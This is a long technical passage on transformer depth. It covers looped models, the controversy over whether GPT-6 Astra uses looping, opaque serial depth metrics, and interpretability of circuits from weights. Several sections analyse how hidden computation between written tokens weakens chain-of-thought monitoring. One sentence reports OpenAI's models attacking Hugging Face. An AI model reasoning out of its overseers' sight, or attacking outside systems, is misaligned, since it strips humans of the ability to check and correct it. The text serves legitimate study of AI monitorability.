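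The paper's main evidence is a pair of models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. The one with 32 layers of width 4096 reached a loss of 2.298, and the one with 64 layers of width 2816 reached 2.417. The paper gives conflicting parameter counts for this pair, with the deeper model larger in one place and smaller in another. The deeper model's dimensions imply 6.4 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion for the other. That difference would normally change the loss by only about 0.01, so it can't explain the gap. However, each model was trained only once, and all used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited the deeper one less well.

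The gap is hard to reconcile with the flat optimum. Both models have aspect ratios between 20 and 180, yet their losses differ by more than 5% of the total loss, including the irreducible part. The gap is also far larger than the 0.023 by which Pre-LN worsened in DepthBench between aspect ratios of 76 and 28. Either depth becomes more harmful in larger models or the 64-layer run went badly for some other reason. A second run with a tuned learning rate could help show which.

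Fahim and Karim's warning about the largest models is much weaker. They calculate a critical depth of 22 layers for Llama 3 70B, which has 80, by assuming that critical depth grows with the logarithm of the width. Their own gradient measurements fit a power law much better, and a power law that matches their formula at width 512 would give Llama a critical depth of about 51 layers. The logarithmic formula also conflicts with their results at 3 billion parameters, where the best model had 40 layers but the formula gives a critical depth of 19.

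For Pre-LN models, the evidence therefore better supports a rule of constant aspect ratio with a wide margin. The three Llama 3.1 models have ratios between 102 and 130, well within the flat region. The rule may not carry over to other residual designs, since the best models with full attention residuals or hyper-connections in DepthBench had a ratio of about 9. Liu and Gore expect architecture to change the constants a and b but not the exponents. Testing this would require training each new design at many combinations of width and depth, whereas Wang and colleagues trained only three at 1.6 billion parameters.

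## Looped models and the computation between two written tokens

A designer can also make a model deeper without adding layers, by running the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Researchers call such a model a looped transformer and say it has recurrent depth. If a model runs 32 layers twice, it has the depth of a 64-layer model but only the parameters of a 32-layer one.

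In the designs discussed so far, more depth meant more parameters or a narrower stream. Looping adds depth without either, and it also lets a model compute for longer between written tokens. This longer computation became controversial in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra.

### The price of a second pass

The 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B have 7.0 billion parameters in total. Running the layers twice would add no parameters, while 64 separate layers would have 14.0 billion.

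Looping saves only the memory that the weights of extra layers would take up. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains why with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. Each layer receives a different vector on the second pass, so attention produces new keys and values, and the model has to store both sets. It needs about as much computation and key-value storage as a model with 44 separate layers. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the keys and values between the passes, which halved this storage but made the model worse. They also found that more than two passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

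Each layer in a model looped twice has to do useful work at two depths with one set of weights, so the model isn't equivalent to one with twice as many layers. Sharing weights can be an advantage, though. Zhang and colleagues' small model could use isolated facts as a second step because its two halves shared parameters. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also reuses weights, repeating the same eight layers for inputs of any length.

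However, a second pass does not let a model store more facts. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka describes, measured memory and reasoning separately and found that, at a fixed parameter count, looping left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged but improved performance on multi-step maths problems. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model's capacity for facts depends on its number of parameters.

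### How many loops models have used

Looping goes back to *Universal Transformers* (2018), which applied a single layer repeatedly. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) ran groups of four layers up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total depth. Going from 3 loops to 6 would therefore help about as much as going from 6 to 12, which adds twice as much computation.

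Geiping and colleagues took looping furthest in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model has 3.5 billion parameters in two initial layers, four repeated layers and two final ones. The repeated layers receive the output of the initial layers at the start of every loop, so the model keeps access to the original input. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging 32, so users can choose the number after training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, levelled off after about eight loops, while grade-school maths and programming gained from more.

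Later models have used far fewer loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro (2025) runs 48 layers four times. A trained gate can select the output of an earlier pass, but Raschka notes that the released code still computes all four. Loopie (2026), a mixture of experts with 20 billion parameters, uses two loops.

| Model | Separate layers | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
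| Saunshi and colleagues | 4 | up to 12 | up to 48 |
| Geiping and colleagues, average in training | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |
| Geiping and colleagues, highest setting tested | 8, of which 4 repeat | 64 | 260 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Instability is one likely reason for the small numbers of loops. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters deteriorated between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, but a stabilised version trained with up to 12.

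Running layers repeatedly also takes more compute. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models at about the same compute per token, parameter count and storage for keys and values. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra compute, the researchers narrowed the residual stream, then added experts to restore the parameter count. From curves fitted to models with up to 54 billion parameters, *SMELT* estimates that looping reaches the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute. This saving is useful but gives little reason to expect dozens of loops in a commercial model.

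### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information published its report on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

The critics were concerned about the chain of thought, which developers read to check what a model is doing. A model that computes more between tokens may need to write down less of its reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reports that several experts worried less about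 Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy looping and go further if OpenAI made it normal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

Pachocki had replied to the report within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

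A looped model produces a token after its last loop, and it can write out a chain of thought like any other model. Kahn's article instead describes the final answer as the only readable output, and part of the alarm rested on this misunderstanding. Kahn also mentions studies in which looping saved 50% to 90% of the computing power. Savings that large are hard to reconcile with SMELT's matched comparison, or with the fact that an extra pass through a group of layers takes as much computation as adding the same number of new layers.

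### What OpenAI confirmed and what remains unknown

Pachocki confirmed a limit on depth, but did not confirm that Astra is looped. The limit is a multiple of the number of layers in GPT-4, which OpenAI has never published. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have 200 ordinary layers, 100 layers run twice or 50 run four times. Raschka considers looping highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

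GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as the models just before it without contradicting Pachocki. The paper comes from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Greenblatt co-wrote it there before moving to METR, which evaluates AI models.

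Astra's written reasoning can't settle the question. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. But stronger models often write less. Raschka points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and no one attributes that difference to looping.

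Later accounts go further than Pachocki did. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each token. Inc. Russia then summarised an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. In this summary, OpenAI's researchers attribute less transparent reasoning partly to architectural decisions, along with greater capability, training methods and the wish to save compute. That is in tension with Pachocki's September statement, but the summary is second-hand, and "architectural decisions" could mean more layers as easily as loops.

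If Astra does use loops, whether OpenAI can increase the number of loops after training matters more than the number itself. Geiping and colleagues' model can run 8 loops or 64 with the same weights, whereas an ordinary model's depth is fixed once training begins.

### Google DeepMind's opaque serial depth

Pachocki's statement also doesn't specify how to measure the depth of a computation graph. Counting layers doesn't work well across architectures, because it is unclear whether a normalisation step or a layer with an unusual kind of attention should count as one layer.

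In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose counting elementary operations instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points where a person can read what the model has produced. An operation can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so only the longest chain counts.

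Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairing shortens a sum just as it shortened the chain of numbered boxes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
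| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The neurons within a layer compute in parallel, so doubling their number to eight would add only one step to each sum over them, raising the depth to 11.

In a language model with an ordinary chain of thought, every written token is readable, so each one ends the opaque computation that produced it. The opaque depth is therefore that of one pass through the layers, however many tokens the model writes.

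Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters, because an enormous lookup table could otherwise make any network look shallow. No one has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T for the length of the text in tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated:

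| Model | Formula | Bound at the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times the nominal size of the smallest but only 2.6 times its depth. Text length contributes only 340 of the 11,662 steps in the largest model.

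These calculations take hours by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does them in seconds, but its results are 27% to 29% higher than those found by hand because it misses some shortcuts. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models with the same active size. But their example had only 28 layers, and they measured it on a text of 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

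### Redwood's formula

Sheffield and colleagues keep the idea but change the elementary operation. They count any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one as a single step, and they allow the circuit at most 10²⁶ steps. A neuron that multiplies two inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a ReLU takes three steps under DeepMind's rules and one under Redwood's.

They worked through Gemma 3 1B as an example. Most of its layers use attention limited to the last 512 tokens, and one such layer takes 73 steps:

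| Operation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values (sums over 1152 numbers) | 10 |
| Compute attention scores (sums over 256 products) | 9 |
| Scale the scores and exponentiate | 2 |
| Add up the weighted values of 512 tokens | 10 |
| Divide by the sum of the weights | 1 |
| Apply the output matrix (sums over 1024 numbers) | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the stream | 3 |
| Run the MLP, including its normalisation | 28 |

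Sums account for nearly all of the depth. The model has 22 of these layers, which take 73 steps each, and four layers with attention over the whole text, which take 79 steps each. Choosing the output token adds 32 steps, for a total of 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

DeepMind's bound for the same model is 4,490. The difference comes mostly from what counts as one step, so a figure on one scale can't be compared with a figure on the other. (Anything that fits DeepMind's rules also fits Redwood's at the usual precision, so 4,490 is still a valid limit on Redwood's scale, but a loose one.)

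For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The formula assumes an MLP inner width of 4d and a head length of about 128.

With 80 layers, a width of 8192 and 131,072 tokens, as in Llama 3.1 70B, each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps and the whole model 6,880. Changing one quantity at a time gives:

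| Design | Depth | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, width 8192, 131,072 tokens | 6,880 | |
| Twice the text length | 6,960 | +1.2% |
| Twice the width | 7,200 | +4.7% |
| Twice the layers, or the same layers run twice | 13,760 | +100% |

Doubling the width adds under 5%, although it quadruples the parameters in the layers. A second loop adds no parameters and doubles the depth.

Shape matters for the same reason. On a 4096-token text, the formula gives about 1,170 steps for the shallowest 400-million-parameter models in DepthBench, which have 16 layers, and about 4,830 for the deepest, which have 70. Two models of nearly the same size can therefore differ fourfold in how many sequential steps they can run between tokens.

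Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly in proportion to the active parameter count to the power 0.26. From this and the usual growth in training compute, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running an existing stack of layers twice would double the depth immediately.

These figures are upper limits on computational depth, and a trained model may leave much of that depth unused. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half of the stack make little use of what earlier layers in that half add, so 6,880 probably overstates the longest chain the model uses.

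### What counts as readable

The largest differences come from deciding which points a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to whoever applies the measure, but suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and what training optimised the text for. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people should mean roughly what it appears to mean, unless later training changes its meaning.

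Sheffield and colleagues state the second test as fixed conditions. The model must have learned to produce the output from material that people understand, such as prose, code or images. Its developers must not have added new kinds of output, or trained the model to use existing tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Training must not pass error signals from later steps back through the tokens as if the tokens were continuous numbers.

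Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't violate these conditions, even if it garbles the chain of thought. A model can therefore have a low opaque depth and write reasoning that no one can follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because these conditions let a company calculate the depth before training, from the architecture and the training plan. The measure is useful for comparing designs, but it can't show that a finished model's reasoning is readable.

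### Reasoning in vectors

Some models replace written reasoning steps with vectors, an approach called latent reasoning. In COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A written token in Llama 3.1 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits.

The model produces nothing readable between latent steps, so the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of steps. With a thousand latent steps, a model of Llama 3.1 70B's shape would have a depth of about 6.9 million. Among open models with an ordinary chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Looping a model two or four times adds little depth by comparison.

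A model can also write text and pass vectors between steps at the same time. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues introduced in August 2026, writes a token and then mixes the token's embedding with the final vector from the previous step. Its depth grows with every token, because the chain of computation can continue through the vectors without passing through the text. According to Raschka, a version with one billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to maths problems without losing accuracy, but this advantage disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The experiment didn't test whether an ordinary model with more layers would also have written less.

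Looped models can gain the same property with a small change to how they store keys and values. Normally, each loop at a new token reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens, so information can move forward in the text or upward through the layers, but never back down. If the first loop can also read what the last loop stored, a result from the top of the stack returns to the bottom at the next token, and the depth of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Geiping and colleagues proposed a variant that shares keys and values across depths, so the number of loops alone doesn't determine how much a looped model can compute without writing out the steps.

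Recurrent layers can raise the same problem, because they carry a state from token to token. For general recurrent networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth that grows in proportion to text length. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that many current recurrent layers, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, have state updates that can be combined in advance, like the shuffles of the five cups. Their depth therefore grows much more slowly with text length. Kimi K3, which uses layers of this kind, is deeper than ordinary transformers of its size but much shallower than a latent-reasoning model.

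### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and steps that hardly compute anything

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score shows a weakness in the depth measure that Sheffield and colleagues admit. The model has 61 layers and one of the highest depths among open models, but most of that depth comes from Sinkhorn-Knopp, a normalisation procedure that repeats a simple rescaling. The model runs the procedure twice per layer, with about 100 steps each time, which adds about 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 to its depth.

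Each run works on only 16 numbers and uses no trained parameters, so it can't hold a plan or a line of reasoning. The measure counts these steps in full because it depends only on the length of the chain, not on how much computation happens along it.

Sheffield and colleagues also say that without the normalisations, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If the total is at most 17,000, removing 12,200 steps from the longest path leaves at most 4,800. Some other long path would have to avoid the normalisations almost entirely, and they don't identify one.

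They suggest excluding such procedures case by case, or weighting each path by the computation along it. With operations on 256-bit numbers, a whole run on 16 numbers would fit into one step, but this would require other changes to the definition. Until someone works out such a correction, a twofold or threefold difference in depth between unusual architectures means little. Latent reasoning raises the depth by factors of hundreds or thousands, an increase too large for this flaw to hide.

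### How much models can do without writing

Depth describes what an architecture allows, but researchers can also test a finished model directly by requiring it to answer without written reasoning. They express the result as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, found a horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had been doubling every nine months. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues extended the method to puzzles, science, programming and other subjects, and estimated a horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with an uncertainty range of 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

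A rerun of this suite on GPT-6 Astra, which also produced the ten-hop lookup result mentioned earlier, showed a large improvement:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cause and effect | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
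| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Turning these scores into a single time horizon is difficult because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it fails. The direct estimate from the short-answer tests was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The analysts added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the tests Astra had nearly solved gave an estimate of 9 minutes.

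The assumption that Astra would fail every imaginary test is hard to defend, since it did well on some of the longest real tasks. The scores are good evidence that Astra can do much more without writing than GPT-5.5, but they don't support a precise horizon. Astra's ability is also uneven, since the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only a minute or two.

Gould and colleagues also compared open models and estimated that those with 1.3 times as many layers tended to have twice the horizon. On that estimate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, which is close to the difference between GPT-5.5's 3 minutes and Astra's 19. This is only weak evidence that Astra is twice as deep as GPT-5.5, because the 19-minute figure depends on the imaginary tests, deeper open models also differ in size and training, and a repeated layer may help less than a new one.

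Subramani suspected that looping explained Astra's lead on questions that combine several facts, but a model can also improve at such tests without extra depth. In the rerun, Astra's accuracy on competition maths rose by 12 percentage points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. These extra tokens give the model more positions to compute at in parallel, as the filler tokens in Svete and colleagues' theorems do, but they barely change the length of the chain of steps through the layers.

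## Which circuits can be read from the weights

When a model's text does not show how it reached an answer, researchers have to look inside the model. Most methods run it on many texts and study its activations, which vary with the text. The weights are the same for every text, so a circuit found in them would describe the model in general.

In a transformer with only attention layers, the algebra for reading circuits from the weights is exact. Adding even one MLP complicates it, and in deep models researchers have to replace parts of the network with something more readable.

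### Attention alone gives a sum over paths

Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs and left normalisation out of the equations. They ran a model once, recorded every head's attention weights, and then treated those weights as constants. With its attention pattern frozen in this way, each head becomes a fixed linear operation. If H₁ and H₂ are the sums of the heads in the first and second layers, a two-layer model computes

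logits = W_U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) W_E

where 1 stands for the residual connection, which passes the stream on unchanged. Multiplying out gives

logits = W_U W_E + W_U H₁ W_E + W_U H₂ W_E + W_U H₂ H₁ W_E

Each term covers one kind of path from the input token to the output. With two layers of 12 heads, one path bypasses both layers, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a head in each layer, for a total of 169. In general, a path can take any of h heads or the residual connection at each of L layers, so there are (1 + h)^L paths. For 12 layers of 12 heads, that is about 2.3 × 10¹³.

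This number comes entirely from depth, but it is a poor guide to how hard a model is to understand, because most paths may contribute almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of paths by length. With the attention patterns frozen, they first ran the model without letting any head add to the stream, and saved each head's output. On every later run, they inserted the outputs saved from the previous run. Each run admits paths through one more head, and the change in loss measures what those paths contribute. They found that virtual attention heads, the paths through two heads, matter little in their two-layer model, but suspected that such paths matter more in larger models.

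The sum also takes the attention patterns as given. A second-layer head's score depends on the streams at two positions, each with 13 parts (the token itself and 12 head outputs), so the score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The induction circuit depends on one of these, the match between the current token and the previous-token head's output. A twelfth-layer head's score would have about 3 × 10²⁴ terms.

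One can instead ask which pairs of components are able to communicate. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of components. Wang scores every pair in seven models by

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream, R the matrix with which a later one reads from it, and the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. For random orientations, C² averages 1/d. The calculation took 11 minutes for the 130 billion pairs in Pythia 6.9B. The strongest links between heads included the known induction circuits, although the search did not look for them. Wang also used the scores to find two directions in the residual stream whose removal destroyed 82% to 96% of induction in six models. This is good evidence that the weights of deep models contain readable information about attention circuits. A high score shows only that a channel exists,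 however, and the model may never use it.

### What an MLP does to the sum

An MLP breaks the expansion because its nonlinear function does not distribute over a sum, so a neuron's output can't be divided into a share for each path. Suppose one path adds 3 to a neuron's input and another adds −2. The neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but applying ReLU to each path separately and adding the results gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

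The weights can still be analyzed algebraically on either side of an MLP's neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that one can expand the paths into a neuron's input, and that the last MLP's neurons affect the logits linearly. In a one-layer model, only the neurons themselves remain to be interpreted. In a deeper model, the output of one MLP feeds the next, so the difficulty that MLPs introduce grows with depth.

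### More features than dimensions

The width of the residual stream creates another difficulty, called superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A plane can fit only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three that are 120 degrees apart. Each then has an overlap of −½ with the other two, and a ReLU removes this unwanted signal as long as only one feature is active. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√256, or 0.06, so a model can store far more than 256 features if few of them are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first showed this in small trained networks.

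The connections between features are limited by the same lack of space. A model with a vocabulary of 4096 and a width of 256 has 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens. All of them come from the product of two matrices with 2.1 million parameters in total, so training can't set each connection separately. Setting a useful connection may also create others, called interference weights, that do nothing or make predictions worse.

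### Useful and harmful weights in a one-layer model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured which connections help and which interfere in a one-layer model. The model has four attention heads, 1024 MLP neurons and no normalisation, with 2.9 million parameters in all.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The logits are the sum of a direct path from the current token, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. The direct path raises " Mrs" most, attention raises "ely", and the MLP raises "ATION". "E" gets the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

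To study such weights throughout the model, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4096 features to stand in for the MLP, and added its remaining error back in as a correction. They then multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The products are called virtual weights, because the model never stores them separately:

| From | To | Virtual weights (millions, rounded) |
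|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Output token | 21 |
| Current token or position | MLP feature | 21 |
| MLP feature | Output token | 17 |
| Attended token or position, four heads | Output token | 84 |
| Attended token or position, four heads | MLP feature | 84 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, four heads | Attention score | 105 |

The total is 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters.

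They scored each virtual weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p the probability of the output token. With an active source (s = 1), a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 500 times as much, although it is only half as large.

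By these measures, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is interference, because it is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible capital-letter continuations.

A feature's largest weights are only sometimes a good guide to what it responds to. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they helpfully connect it to parts of Chinese characters, but for one that responds to the ends of French words, they connect it to Arabic script. A third feature responds to line breaks in code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches this feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Attention to surrounding code activates the feature,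 and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off elsewhere, so no single weight would reveal how it works.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, with helpful and harmful ones mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness. Removing the least effective weights first cost little:

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
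|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Even the last row leaves 17 times as many weights as the model has parameters. In a random sample of 7765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, many of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. The estimate does not account for how removals interact.

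The likely cause of this interference is a narrow residual stream combined with training that rewards fitting in as many useful connections as possible. Depth can't be the cause, since the model has a single layer, and the interference appears even on the direct path, which bypasses the MLP. The evidence comes from one model that was trained on only 98 million tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so the amount of interference might change with more training. Turner and colleagues suspect that using tokens and features as the units also keeps the description dense. Units such as languages or parts of speech might need fewer connections, but the team did not test this.

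### Replacing the MLPs of a deep model

For deeper models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer l, the reconstructed output is

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

where aₖ holds the activities of the features that read at layer k, and Wₖ→ₗ their contributions to layer l. Training minimises the error in all the MLP outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

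The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced the MLPs entirely, the model's most probable next token stayed the same for 50% of the prompts tested. The test left out every token that the original model had predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The share would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

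To explain one specific output, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation and add the transcoder's errors back in as separate terms. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the correction forces it to. The influence of one feature on another is now linear:

influence of s on t = activity of s × virtual weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows from the prompt to the output. The usual pruning removes about 90% of the graph's nodes and 20% of the behaviour it explains.

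For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main routes to "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and makes the names of sports in general more likely. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and makes basketball in particular more likely. Suppressing the features on either route greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but affected the other route less, which supports the view that the two routes contribute in parallel.

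How much the features explain depends on the measure. In one example graph, they accounted for 80% of the inputs to important nodes, but only 61% of the influence from prompt to output followed paths with no error term. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. The second figure is lower in both cases because a single error term excludes the whole path.

A replacement model can also reconstruct the original well while using a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disturbing both models and comparing the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies accumulated over further layers, so depth is an obstacle here.

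The virtual weights of this larger model also show interference. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting connections by how often the two features were active together made the list more readable, but this method misses features that suppress others. Limiting the analysis to features active in two-digit addition worked better. For example, features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" connect to features for sums that end in 5. So researchers can read some circuits of a deep model from the weights once they know which features belong to the task.

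### Explaining where the heads attend

Freezing attention leaves out the most interesting part of some computations. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the heads attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this explanation by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features fᵢ with activities aᵢ, and the stream at the earlier position a sum of features gⱼ with activities bⱼ, then

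score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gⱼ)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of the heads that copied "Sally" matched "Aunt" with a feature at "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. Weakening this feature in the attention scores made the model predict other aunts' names instead.

Another example compares the true statement that a banana is yellow with the false statement that it is red. Similar features carried information from "banana" to the colour in both cases, but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it does not. A graph with frozen attention can't show this comparison.

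Depth limited this method too, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by describing the residual stream with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each connection spans one layer. But they lost the linear treatment of the MLPs that transcoders provide. The method also explains individual attention scores better than it explains the resulting attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one position only because the others scored low.

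### Designs meant to be easier to read

Instead of decoding an ordinary model, developers can train one that should be easier to read. Bilinear MLPs address the nonlinearity. They are gated MLPs without the nonlinear function, so each neuron simply multiplies two linear projections of its input. If both projections receive 3 from one path and −2 from another, the result is

(3 − 2)² = 9 − 12 + 4 = 1

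The 9 and the 4 come from the individual paths, and the −12 comes from their interaction. Each output is therefore an exact sum over pairs of inputs, and one matrix contains the weights of all the pairs.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce and colleagues decomposed these matrices into their eigenvectors. In image classifiers and small language models, a few eigenvectors often captured much of the model's behaviour. Pearce and colleagues also used the weights alone to identify small language circuits and construct images that mislead the classifiers.

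Removing the nonlinearity from the gate seems to reduce performance only slightly. In Shazeer's comparison of gates, the bilinear version's log-perplexity was 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's. But depth still has an effect without the nonlinearity. Even with frozen attention and no normalisation, each bilinear layer doubles the maximum number of inputs that can be multiplied together, so a single term can combine up to 4096 inputs after 12 layers. Bilinear MLPs also do nothing to prevent superposition.

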